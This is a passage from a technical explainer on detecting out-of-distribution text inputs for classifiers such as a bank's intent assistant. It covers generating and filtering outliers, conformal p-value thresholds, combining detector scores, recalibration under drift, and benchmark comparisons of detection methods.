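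Training the third label can also reduce accuracy on the original task. Accuracy on ID texts changed by less than 4 points for seven of the eight pairs, but it fell from 83.5% to 68.9% when the OOD texts were about sexual content, drugs and weapons. Real outliers caused a similar fall, to 73.5%, so poor generation is not the main cause. Keeping the original classifier and training a separate detector avoids the problem. On Civil Comments, this left accuracy at 92.0%. The detector accepted 8.1% of film reviews and 14.5% of ToxiGen texts, close to the results of the three-label model.

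The generator's size made some difference. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, the detector accepted 13.6% of film reviews and 18.8% of ToxiGen examples, but it still accepted no mathematics problems.

The results look better than a builder should expect because the prompts describe the test sets in more detail than a bank would know about its future OOD messages. The GSM8K prompt specifies final answers after four hash signs, as in the real dataset, and the ToxiGen prompt lists minority groups for the statements to target.

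### A procedure for generating outliers

For the bank, these findings suggest the following steps:

1. **Write down the scope.** List every supported intent with its limits. If the assistant can raise a card limit but not lower one, say so, since such cases will decide many of the labels later.
2. **Gather near and far outliers.** Ask a model for banking services that are not on the list, then for messages about each one, with real customer messages as examples of length and tone. Far outliers are easier to collect than to generate, and questions from a public dataset will do.
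3. **Remove messages that are really ID.** Give a different model the scope and have it assign each message to an intent or to none, and discard those that match an intent. Then check a random sample by hand. If 20 of 200 messages turn out to be ID, the true share is probably between 6% and 14%.
4. **Check diversity.** Delete near-duplicates and count how many messages and labels remain.
5. **Train.** Start with about 1,000 outliers. Outlier exposure suits a clean set and the contrastive loss a noisy one. Compare accuracy on the supported intents before and after.
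6. **Test on outliers from another source**, ideally real customer messages, and otherwise messages that people wrote about services left out of step 2.

In step 3, discarding every outlier whose embedding lies close to the reference set would also remove the near-OOD messages most useful to the bank. A thesaurus alone is not enough. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it removed about 20% of the proposed labels for emotions and question types but only 2% for news, where overlapping topics are rarely synonyms.

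### How outlier training fails

Training on outliers that are too easy improves the detector little. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before. The near-OOD result with CIFAR-100 may have a similar cause. With any of the losses, the detectors accepted less than 1.5% of new OpenImages photographs, so they had learned to recognise those very well. But CIFAR-10 images look like CIFAR-100 images, and a detector that relies on the general look of a photograph would accept them. Step 2 includes both easy and hard outliers because giving hard ones more weight made Hendrycks and colleagues' detector slightly worse at catching plain noise.

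Mislabelled outliers do the most visible damage. On TREC-10, outlier exposure with generated examples reduced accuracy on the known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%, while the contrastive loss left it at 96.4%. More than half of the labels GPT-3 proposed for that dataset overlapped with known classes, which are as broad as "entity" and "human". In principle, a few mislabelled texts should only lower the classifier's confidence. If a fraud report appears once as ID and once as an outlier, the ideal prediction with four intents is 0.625 for fraud and 0.125 for each of the others, so the classifier still chooses fraud. But TREC-10 has only about 2,800 training questions, against 100,000 outliers. A new question probably resembled some outlier more than any training question, and when the probabilities are nearly uniform, small errors can change which class ranks first. Xu and colleagues confirmed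 that the size of the training set matters by shrinking the one for AGNews. Outlier exposure then reduced accuracy by more than 35 points, and the contrastive loss reduced it by less than 10.

A large set of outliers can still be too uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, respectively, so going from 10 to 30 classes helped, but going from 30 to 50 made almost no difference. Language models tend to repeat themselves when a prompt contains examples. Of the three generated mathematics problems that Abbas and colleagues print, two ask how long two people need to finish a job together, and one of the questions in the prompt is on the same subject.

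The last risk is that the detector learns the generator's style. If every ID message comes from a hurried customer and every outlier from a language model, the detector can separate them in training by grammar and typing errors alone. It would then flag well-written fraud reports and accept a badly spelled request to trade shares. None of these studies tests for this directly, but Abbas and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence. Their detector caught every problem in GSM8K, which is human-written, so it can't have relied on machine style alone. Their ToxiGen result is less informative because a language model wrote that dataset. A detector that only recognised machine-written text would still separate it well from real readers' comments.

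The film reviews seem to have a milder form of the problem. Real SST-2 texts are often lowercase fragments of a few words, whereas the generated reviews are complete and often enthusiastic sentences. That mismatch may partly explain why the detector accepted 10.2% of the real reviews after training on generated ones and 0.1% after training on real ones.

A bank can reduce the risk by having the model that generated the outliers rewrite some of the bank's supported messages, then adding the rewrites to the ID training data. Style then no longer predicts the label. If the detector flags many held-out rewrites as OOD, it is still relying on style.

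### Novelty that nobody anticipated

Several results show that detectors trained on outliers can also recognise kinds of outliers they did not see in training. This matters because builders can write prompts only for the kinds of novelty they think of, and OOD detection is meant to catch the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers greatly improved detection of texts from datasets kept out of training. Abbas and colleagues trained a detector on Civil Comments with generated outliers that imitated ToxiGen and GSM8K, and it rejected all the Python problems in MBPP.

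Both cases involve far-OOD text, where almost any varied set of outliers seems to help. Results on near-OOD text support the objection more. Xu and colleagues improved detection of classes whose labels they had removed, but their generator often produced labels close to the removed ones. When they held out "sadness", for example, it produced "despair" and "disappointment". On TACRED, where the missing relations would be harder for a model to guess, the AUROC rose only from 0.463 to 0.509, while using real examples of those relations gave 0.890. With CIFAR-100, outliers of the wrong kind made detection worse.

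Training on outliers is therefore best used to supplement a score that does not depend on them. For unknown conditions, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* recommends using the "none of these" classifier's highest known-class probability as the score, because it still reflects the classifier's confidence when the training outliers turn out to be unrepresentative. The bank could also keep its Mahalanobis detector and compare the two detectors on real messages.

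After launch, the bank can label the unsupported requests that customers send and use them in place of guessed examples. Real outliers gave by far the best results in Xu and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 0.988 on AGNews compared with 0.826 for their full method. But those outliers came from the same held-out class as the test texts, so a similar gain is likely only for requests that recur.

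## Setting the threshold

A bank with a detector still has to decide which scores are high enough to flag. The usual rule needs only in-distribution (ID) texts. The builder scores a held-out set of them, called the calibration set, and sets the threshold so that 95% of the scores fall at or below it. With 1,000 calibration messages, the 50 highest-scoring ones are above the threshold.

The calibration messages must be separate from those used to fit the detector or to choose its layer, temperature or number of neighbours. Suppose a Mahalanobis detector estimates its covariance matrix from 1,536 messages with 768-dimensional Gaussian embeddings. The average squared distance is about 768 for those messages but about 1,540 for new ID messages, because the estimated covariance matrix fits the first group too closely. A threshold set on the first group would flag nearly every new message.

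The 95% rule controls false alarms but not the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) notes that this share ranges from 32% to 91% on the OpenOOD image benchmark with CIFAR-10 as ID.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a score is among the calibration scores. For a calibration set of n ID texts, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration texts scoring at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

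The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the detector and fix all its settings.
2. Score the calibration texts, say 99 of them.
3. Score the new text and count the calibration scores that are at least as high. Suppose there are 2.
4. Compute p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03, and flag the text if p is at most the chosen level. At the 5% level, the bank flags this one.

The added 1 counts the new text itself. If that text is ID, it is one of 100 texts from the same source and is equally likely to have any rank. Its p-value is 0.05 or less only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/100. Ties can lower this probability but not raise it.

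With n calibration texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector needs at least 19 calibration texts to flag anything at the 5% level and at least 99 at the 1% level. Converting scores to p-values with one fixed calibration set never reverses the order of two texts, so it does not make a weak detector better at separating ID from OOD texts.

### What the guarantee covers

The chance of flagging a new ID text is at most the chosen level, for any score and any distribution of ID texts. This only requires that the calibration texts and the new text be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

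The guarantee doesn't cover the share of OOD texts that the detector catches. A detector that gave each text a random score would also meet the guarantee, but it would catch only 5% of OOD texts at the 5% level. The guarantee applies to ID messages as a whole, not to each intent. If 2% of the bank's supported messages were about a rare intent, the detector could flag all of them and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

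The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but the bank has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show that for a level α and continuous scores, the actual rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of calibration texts and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. At the 5% level, the middle 90% of this distribution runs from about 2% to 9% with 99 calibration texts, and from about 4.2% to 5.8% with 1,999. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and found a close match.

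A builder who wants more certainty can use a stricter cut-off. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses the Beta distribution to find a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate within a limit with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure that the rate stays within 5%, a bank with 99 calibration texts would have to flag only texts with p ≤ 0.02, so it would no longer flag the text with p = 0.03. With 1,999 calibration texts, it could use a cut-off of about 0.044.

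### When OOD texts are rare

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector flags 5% of ID texts and catches 90% of OOD texts:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 9,900 | 495 |
| OOD | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If 10% of requests were OOD, 900 of the same detector's 1,350 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct when 1% of requests are OOD, the bank would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9% and still catch 90% of OOD texts.

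Whether 495 false alarms are acceptable depends on whether the bank responds to a flag by asking the customer to rephrase or by sending the message to an employee. Either way, the bank should estimate the OOD share of real traffic from a labelled sample before choosing a level.

If the bank can process messages in batches, it can limit the expected share of flags that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. For a target share q, the procedure sorts the p-values of the m texts in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the k texts with the smallest p-values.

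This procedure requires many calibration texts. For 10,000 requests and q = 0.1, flagging 100 of them requires 100 p-values of at most 0.001, which is impossible with fewer than 999 calibration texts. With only 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the procedure would flag either nothing or at least 1,000 requests.

### Combining several scores

The bank may want to use several detectors, such as a Mahalanobis distance, a likelihood ratio and a classifier trained on outliers. Flagging a message when any of the three has p ≤ 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate to about 14% if their errors are independent, and it could reach 15% if they are not.

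Averaging the p-values can still produce too many false alarms. Suppose the first p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, as it should be for ID texts. Let the second equal 0.1 minus the first whenever the first is below 0.1, and equal the first otherwise. The second is then uniform too, but the average is exactly 0.05 for 10% of ID texts, so a test that flags averages of 0.05 or less has a false alarm rate of 10% instead of the intended 5%.

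Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, give corrections that work however the p-values depend on one another. For K p-values, a builder can use twice their mean, e (about 2.72) times their geometric mean, or K times the smallest. The choice matters, as two invented messages show:

| Three p-values | Twice the mean | e × geometric mean | 3 × smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
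| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.054 | 0.06 |

At the 5% level, the smallest p-value works better when one detector gives a strong signal, and the mean works better when all three agree. The builder must choose the rule in advance, because trying every rule and keeping the lowest result would raise the false alarm rate again.

A simpler option is to combine the raw scores into one number and calibrate that number once. Reehorst and Schniter do this, calibrating on ID data that they did not use to design the combination. The calibration then accounts for any dependence between the detectors, so it needs no correction factor. The bank could calibrate GNOME's average of two standardised distances this way. Merging p-values is more useful when the detectors have different calibration sets.

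### Polysemantic Dropout

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, apply conformal p-values to language models fine-tuned for a specialty. They expected such a model to store its specialist knowledge redundantly, so that switching off some of its neurons would change its answers to familiar questions less easily. The detector works as follows:

1. Generate an answer and list the 30 most active neurons in one layer at the last token.
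2. Switch off five of them, generate again, and ask a GPT-4o model whether the meaning has changed. If not, switch off five more and repeat.
3. Record the fraction of the layer's neurons that it took to change the answer. This is the dropout tolerance, and the anomaly score is one minus it.
4. Convert the score to a conformal p-value.
5. Repeat for layers 7, 15 and 22, and use twice the mean of the three p-values.

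They tested two models based on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The OOD questions came from COVID-QA, on research about the coronavirus, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The AUROCs were:

| Score | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
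| One p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Three layers combined | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The jump in AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 between the first two rows is suspicious, because a single p-value only re-expresses the raw score and should not raise it. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their baselines are also all variants of the same dropout score, so the results don't show whether the method beats a Mahalanobis distance or a likelihood ratio.

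The question format may also affect the score. Multiple-choice answers changed more easily than free-text ones, and MedMCQA consists entirely of multiple-choice questions.

For EYE-LLaMA, the false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen level at every level tested, up to 50%. For MentaLLaMA, it exceeded the chosen level at some of the higher levels, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative calibration data.

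In one check on EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions, dropout changed 91% of answers at layer 7 but only 56% at layer 22. The method skips any layer where dropout doesn't change the answer, and treats the question as in-distribution if this happens at all three layers. Giving unchanged answers the lowest anomaly score would be simpler and would keep every p-value defined. The main practical obstacle is computation, since one question can require more than a dozen extra answers, each checked by a second model.

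### SCOPE

A detector that runs before the model answers needs much less compute. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state at each layer of a frozen decoder, using ID texts and a sample of OOD texts. It keeps the layer that best separates ID texts from held-out OOD texts of the same kind, then sets the threshold on separate ID texts at the 5% level. The classifier raised the time for one pass through the model from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

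They compared this classifier with other scores at the chosen layer, including Mahalanobis distance. The table gives averages over five random splits, with the share of test texts flagged at the calibrated threshold:

| ID texts | Test texts | Linear, AUROC | Linear, flagged | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Translation data | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
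| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| CLINC150, travel | CLINC150, banking | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| BANKING77, 38 intents | The other 39 intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| BANKING77, 38 intents | Paraphrases of supported requests | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| SST-2 | More SST-2 | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

In the second row, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC but caught no OOD texts. This can happen if OOD texts outscore most ID texts but none reaches the top 5% of ID scores. A builder should therefore check the catch rate at the actual threshold. The fourth row is closest to the bank's near-OOD problem, and neither score is good enough there.

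Li, Wang and colleagues also test whether a whole stream of messages has changed. They start with an evidence value of 1, multiply it by about 6 for each flagged message and by about 0.74 for each accepted one, and raise an alarm at 100. Three flags in a row at the start are enough, since 6³ = 216. If the true flag rate never exceeds the calibrated 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream.

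With these settings, the evidence tends to grow only when the detector flags more than about 15% of messages. In the base-rate example, it flags 5.85%, so this test would be unlikely to detect the OOD requests. It is better suited to large changes in traffic.

### When ID traffic changes

In the SCOPE experiment, a language model reworded 500 banking requests without changing their intent, and Mahalanobis distance flagged every paraphrase as OOD. A threshold set on older messages could fail in the same way if the bank's customers began using AI to write to it, because old and new ID texts would no longer be exchangeable.

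Smaller changes matter too. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, across its settings, detectors calibrated on in-distribution training data had 1.94 times the intended false-alarm rate. In the base-rate example, that would mean about 960 false alarms instead of 495.

The calibration set may also be unrepresentative from the start. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated harmless prompts can differ substantially from real chatbot traffic, so a threshold set on them may not keep its intended false-alarm rate. *SpecGuard* (2026) found a similar problem with a detector for hidden triggers planted in language models. The detector's scores on normal inputs differed between chat, mathematics, code and summarisation, although triggered inputs remained distinguishable in all four. The recommended fix is to recalibrate on representative traffic rather than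 train a new detector.

For the bank, this means regularly drawing a random sample of all incoming messages, labelling it, and using the ID messages in it as the new calibration set. Labelling only accepted messages would leave out the ID messages that the old threshold wrongly flagged, which would make the new threshold too low.

When the proportions of different kinds of ID messages change but each kind stays the same, the bank can reweight its existing calibration set. If fraud reports become twice as common relative to other messages, each fraud report in the set counts double. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes this method and its main requirement, which is that the calibration set already cover the kinds of ID text that now arrive, because reweighting cannot make up for a style of message the set lacks.

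Yamada and colleagues use labels from live traffic to limit the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. People label every flagged input and a random fraction of accepted ones. If they label 10% of accepted inputs, each OOD input they find in that sample counts as ten. The system then adjusts the threshold, and periodically the score itself, to keep the estimated share of missed OOD inputs below a limit such as 5%. Their experiments use images. The guarantee assumes that the ID and OOD sources stay the same. If either changes, the share of missed OOD inputs may exceed the limit until enough new labels arrive.

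Automatic monitoring can indicate when to collect new labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor on classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The monitor detected the distribution shift in 694 of 800 test cases, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10% depending on the classifier. But a rise in the bank's flag rate could mean more OOD requests or a change in ID messages, and the bank would need labels to distinguish the two.

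Letting the detector update itself without labels is risky. *Self-Poisoning* describes detectors that add the most anomalous texts in each batch to a store of OOD examples. When a batch contains only ID texts, the most unusual of them enter the store, and the detector becomes more likely to flag similar ID texts.

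## How the methods rank on text benchmarks

A well-chosen threshold can't fix a score that ranks texts badly, so a builder also needs to know which scores rank them well. Most published comparisons on text use a few datasets, and a dataset can be easy or hard depending on how researchers split it.

### The standard test sets

| ID texts | OOD texts | Type | Example of an OOD text |
|---|---|---|---|
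| 20 Newsgroups: about 18,000 posts on 20 topics | Other corpora | Far | A film review |
| SST-2: almost 70,000 film-review excerpts | Other corpora | Far | A newsgroup post about motorcycles |
| CLINC150: 22,500 queries for 150 intents | 1,200 queries outside the list | Near | "create a contact labeled mom" |
| ROSTD: about 43,000 requests | 4,590 requests outside the list | Near | "What color goes well with navy blue?" |
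| SNIPS: about 14,500 requests for 7 intents | Held-out intents | Near | A request to rate a book |
| News Category: about 210,000 headlines in 42 categories | Held-out categories | Near | A headline from an unseen category |

CLINC150's OOD queries are realistic because they resemble the supported ones in style. Larson and colleagues took some from queries that crowd workers wrote for one of the 150 supported intents but that matched none of them. The rest came from prompts about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. The test portion has 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 OOD ones. In the first experiments, a threshold on BERT's top probability caught 52.3% of the OOD queries. Training BERT with a 151st intent for OOD queries caught 40.3% with 100 OOD training examples and 59.2% with 250.

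To build ROSTD, Gangal and colleagues showed annotators examples of every supported intent and asked for sensible, grammatical sentences that fit none of them. Two other annotators checked each sentence. The SNIPS test set has only 700 requests, about 100 per intent, which is one reason to average results over several choices of held-out intents, as Gangal and colleagues did.

Papers can use the same dataset for different tests. With News Category, Arora and colleagues kept the five most frequent categories as ID, while Baran and colleagues merged similar categories into 17 and kept seven as ID, so their results on "unseen news categories" are not comparable. The tests that use 20 Newsgroups differ even more. Several detectors separate its posts from other corpora almost perfectly, but Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, used it for a near-OOD test that treated for-sale posts as anomalous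 and the other 19 topics as normal. None of the 330 combinations of embedding and detector they tried reached an AUROC of 0.75. The for-sale posts are probably hard to recognise because some offer computers or motorcycles, which have their own topics in the collection.

### Eight scores from one classifier

Baran and colleagues compared eight scores using the same fine-tuned RoBERTa-base classifiers, so differences between the scores do not come from the encoder. They trained each classifier five times and averaged the results. Besides MSP, energy and nearest neighbours, they tested:

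- ViM, which combines the logits with information from the embedding.
- GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients in the classification layer.
- KL matching, which compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for each class.
- ReAct and DICE, which modify the network before computing energy. ReAct caps large activations, and DICE keeps only some of the weights.

The table gives AUROCs. The first three columns of results use news headlines as the ID data. The fourth averages six tests in which the classifier was trained on one group of newsgroup topics (computers, politics or sports) and the OOD posts came from another. The last averages six background shifts between the review datasets SST-2, IMDB and Yelp.

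| Score | Unseen news categories | Tweets | Reviews | Unseen newsgroup topics | Background shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| GradNorm | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| KL matching | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| DICE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
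| ViM | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Energy beat MSP when the topic changed but was slightly worse on all six background shifts. ReAct stayed within 0.01 of energy on every dataset. Nearest neighbours beat MSP on every dataset, although no method did well on unseen news categories. ViM was best on unseen newsgroup topics but did worse than MSP on IMDB and Yelp reviews when the classifier had trained on headlines. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM is sensitive to long texts after training on short ones.

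Another test used nonsense headlines, made by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. When the words came from supported categories, MSP had an AUROC of only 0.59 and nearest neighbours 0.68. The classifier evidently relies more on which words occur than on their order. A bank's detector may therefore miss an unsupported request that uses the vocabulary of a supported one.

Baran and colleagues used the settings each method's original paper recommended, which were mostly for images, so DICE and KL matching might do better with tuning. The benchmark also leaves out Mahalanobis distance and frozen encoders. Results from Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder would have done better on the far-OOD reviews.

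### The type of shift can reverse the ranking

Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2 of similar size. They expected the two to have opposite strengths. Write m for a text's semantic features and b for its background features. If these are independent, and b does not depend on the class, the ideal classifier gives class y the probability

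p(y | x) = p(b) p(m | y) p(y) / Σ_k p(b) p(m | k) p(k)

The factor p(b) appears in every term and cancels, so an unfamiliar background doesn't affect the classifier's confidence. A language model estimates the probability of the whole text, p(b) p(m), which depends on both background and meaning, but ordinary variation in the background can hide a change in meaning.

The AUROCs fit this account:

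| ID and OOD texts | Shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories, the other 36 | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entry, the other ten | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Review datasets, average of six pairs | Background | 0.928 | 0.702 |
| Sentence-pair datasets, average of six pairs | Background | 0.829 | 0.646 |

Perplexity performed best on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except the one with MNLI as ID and RTE as OOD. But with RoBERTa-large, MSP nearly matched perplexity on the one background shift that Arora and colleagues retested with larger models. They suggest that the larger classifier's embeddings retain some background features.

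Most of these background shifts are easy to detect given OOD examples. A logistic regression on word counts, trained on part of the OOD data, had an AUROC of at least 0.967 on all 12. Its AUROC was only 0.720 on unseen news categories, lower than that of MSP.

Both scores failed on most of the "challenge" datasets, which researchers design to expose weaknesses in classifiers. When the OOD texts were MNLI pairs with "and true is true" appended five times to the first sentence, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, because repetition makes text easier to predict, and MSP had 0.516. On film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment, perplexity scored 0.535 and MSP 0.637. Such edits barely change the vocabulary, and the classifier was trained on both sentiments, so its confidence is unlikely to drop much.

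### No single winner on eight datasets

Researchers also run similar tests under the name "anomaly detection". *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares 19 methods on eight datasets. It treats one class in each dataset as anomalous, reduces that class to 3–6% of the texts, and fits the detectors on normal texts without using their class labels.

Sixteen of the methods apply a general anomaly detector to frozen embeddings, either from BERT or from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The most successful detector was LUNAR, a neural network that learns from each text's distances to its nearest neighbours. The other three methods process the text directly. One of them, DATE, trains a transformer to recognise which words in a normal text have been replaced. The AUROCs were:

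| Dataset | Anomalous class | DATE | LUNAR, BERT | LUNAR, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | World news | 0.812 | 0.769 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | Entertainment | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.973 |
| N24News | Food | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.832 |
| Emotion | Fear | 0.629 | 0.519 | 0.933 |
| Yelp | Negative reviews | 0.609 | 0.652 | 0.945 |
| Film reviews | Negative reviews | 0.519 | 0.469 | 0.647 |
| Email | Spam | 0.970 | 0.842 | 0.934 |
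| Text messages | Spam | 0.940 | 0.695 | 0.719 |

LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings had the best result of all 19 methods on five datasets. ECOD, which checks how extreme each number in the embedding is, did best on film reviews, with a score of 0.737. DATE did best on the two spam collections, which Li and colleagues attribute to obvious signs in the wording, such as phone numbers and urgent phrases.

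LUNAR's average rose from 0.69 with BERT embeddings to 0.86 with OpenAI embeddings, but Deep SVDD's fell from 0.56 to 0.52, so a better embedding does not help every detector. LUNAR's gain is not mainly due to the OpenAI embeddings having four times as many dimensions. In a separate test on AGNews, compressing them to BERT's 768 dimensions lowered LUNAR's AUROC only from 0.907 to 0.890, compared with 0.790 when it used BERT embeddings.

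Some of the benchmark's labels are questionable. Two of the "world news" anomalies that Li and colleagues show are stock-market reports, although business news counts as normal. Their precision-recall figures also contain errors. On Yelp, they report an AUROC of 0.598 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.864 for ECOD with OpenAI embeddings, but the area could not exceed about 0.66 given that AUROC and the share of anomalies.

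Xiao and Fan tested ten detectors on 33 embeddings and 12 datasets. With the best embedding for each dataset, nearest neighbours had the highest average AUROC, at 0.907, and the three deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simpler ones. These scores are optimistic for every detector, because a builder would need labelled anomalies to find the best embedding. Nearest neighbours scored 0.777 averaged over all embeddings, just behind an autoencoder at 0.789, and 0.698 with BERT embeddings alone. DATE did not repeat its win on text-message spam, where it scored 0.729, while nearest neighbours averaged 0.746 over all embeddings and reached 0.946 with the best one.

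Xiao and Fan also gave instruction-tuned models 100 normal texts in a prompt and asked for anomaly scores. Mistral 7B averaged 0.559, compared with 0.792 for nearest neighbours on embeddings from a Mistral model. The prompt did much better when positive film excerpts were normal and negative ones anomalous (0.821 against 0.537), a distinction the model can judge directly. Llama 3 8B scored exactly 0.500 on three datasets, perhaps because it gave every text the same score. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so these results are weak evidence of how well prompting works today.

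### Better backbones narrow the gap between detectors

Barkley and colleagues tested whether the choice of detector still matters as the pretrained model that supplies the embeddings (the backbone) improves. They kept every backbone frozen, averaged the hidden states of each text's tokens, and fitted two detectors without labels. One measures a new text's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the whole reference set. The other, ReSCOPED, uses the density of reference embeddings around the text.

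ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise added to the reference embeddings. From this network it estimates g(z), the direction and rate at which the log-density rises fastest at the embedding z, and κ(z), which measures how sharply the log-density curves there. It combines them as

T(z) = ‖g(z)‖² / κ(z)

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, g(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T is the squared length of z divided by d. With 768 dimensions, a typical embedding has a squared length near 768 and a T near 1. An embedding at the centre has a T of 0, which is unusual even though the density is highest there. ReSCOPED estimates how common each value of T is among the reference texts and gives rare values a high anomaly score, whether they are low or high.

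The near-OOD test used CLINC150's out-of-list queries. The far-OOD test used SST film reviews as ID and samples from other corpora as OOD. The AUROCs were:

| Frozen backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
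| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With BERT, ReSCOPED did better on CLINC150 and Mahalanobis distance did better on SST, but with Qwen3-4B the two detectors differed by at most 0.003 on each dataset. Both improved on CLINC150 as the backbone grew. On SST, the gap narrowed because ReSCOPED improved. Mahalanobis distance did better on SST with BERT than with any Qwen3 model, so a newer backbone does not guarantee better far-OOD detection.

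Only eight of the study's 59 combinations of backbone and task involve text, but the image results follow the same pattern. On a difficult near-OOD test with ImageNet photographs, the gap between the detectors fell from 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 image model to 0.005 with the largest.

An AUROC of 0.903 still leaves many errors on CLINC150. Mahalanobis distance with Qwen3-4B had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.683 for OOD queries, compared with 0.447 with BERT. Random scores would get about 0.18, the share of OOD queries in the test set.

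ReSCOPED has about 8 million parameters and adds 5.4 milliseconds per text with Qwen3-4B. It no longer beats Mahalanobis distance with that model, so developers have little reason to accept the extra complexity.

### F1 depends on how many intents are known

Intent detection studies often withhold some intents from training and report F1 on the unknown class instead of AUROC. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) compares eight methods this way. The method it proposes uses a frozen sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, divides each intent into two clusters and draws a boundary around each cluster. DA-ADB, an earlier method, trains its encoder and learns one boundary per intent.

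The table gives F1 on the unknown intents of BANKING77. The second column gives the calculated score of a detector that flags every message as unknown, assuming all intents are equally common.

| Intents known | Flag everything | MSP | DA-ADB | Two clusters per intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86 | 39 | 87 | 94 |
| 50% | 67 | 46 | 80 | 88 |
| 75% | 40 | 46 | 69 | 86 |

When only a quarter of the intents are known, DA-ADB scores 87, 1 point more than a detector that flags every message. As more intents become known, its score falls, but its lead over that detector grows to 29 points. Xu, Kang and Lü attribute the general decline in scores to greater overlap between known and unknown intents, but part of it occurs because unknown messages become rarer.

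Their own method had the highest F1 on unknown intents in every test, though they used some OOD examples to set the width of its boundaries. It could also do poorly on known intents. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, its F1 was 87 on unknown intents and 66 on known ones, compared with 86 and 88 for DA-ADB.

Rankings also changed between datasets. With a quarter of the intents known, KNNCL, a contrastive nearest-neighbour method, scored 94 on CLINC150 but only 15 on Stack Overflow questions, where an older density-based method scored 37.

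### The methods side by side

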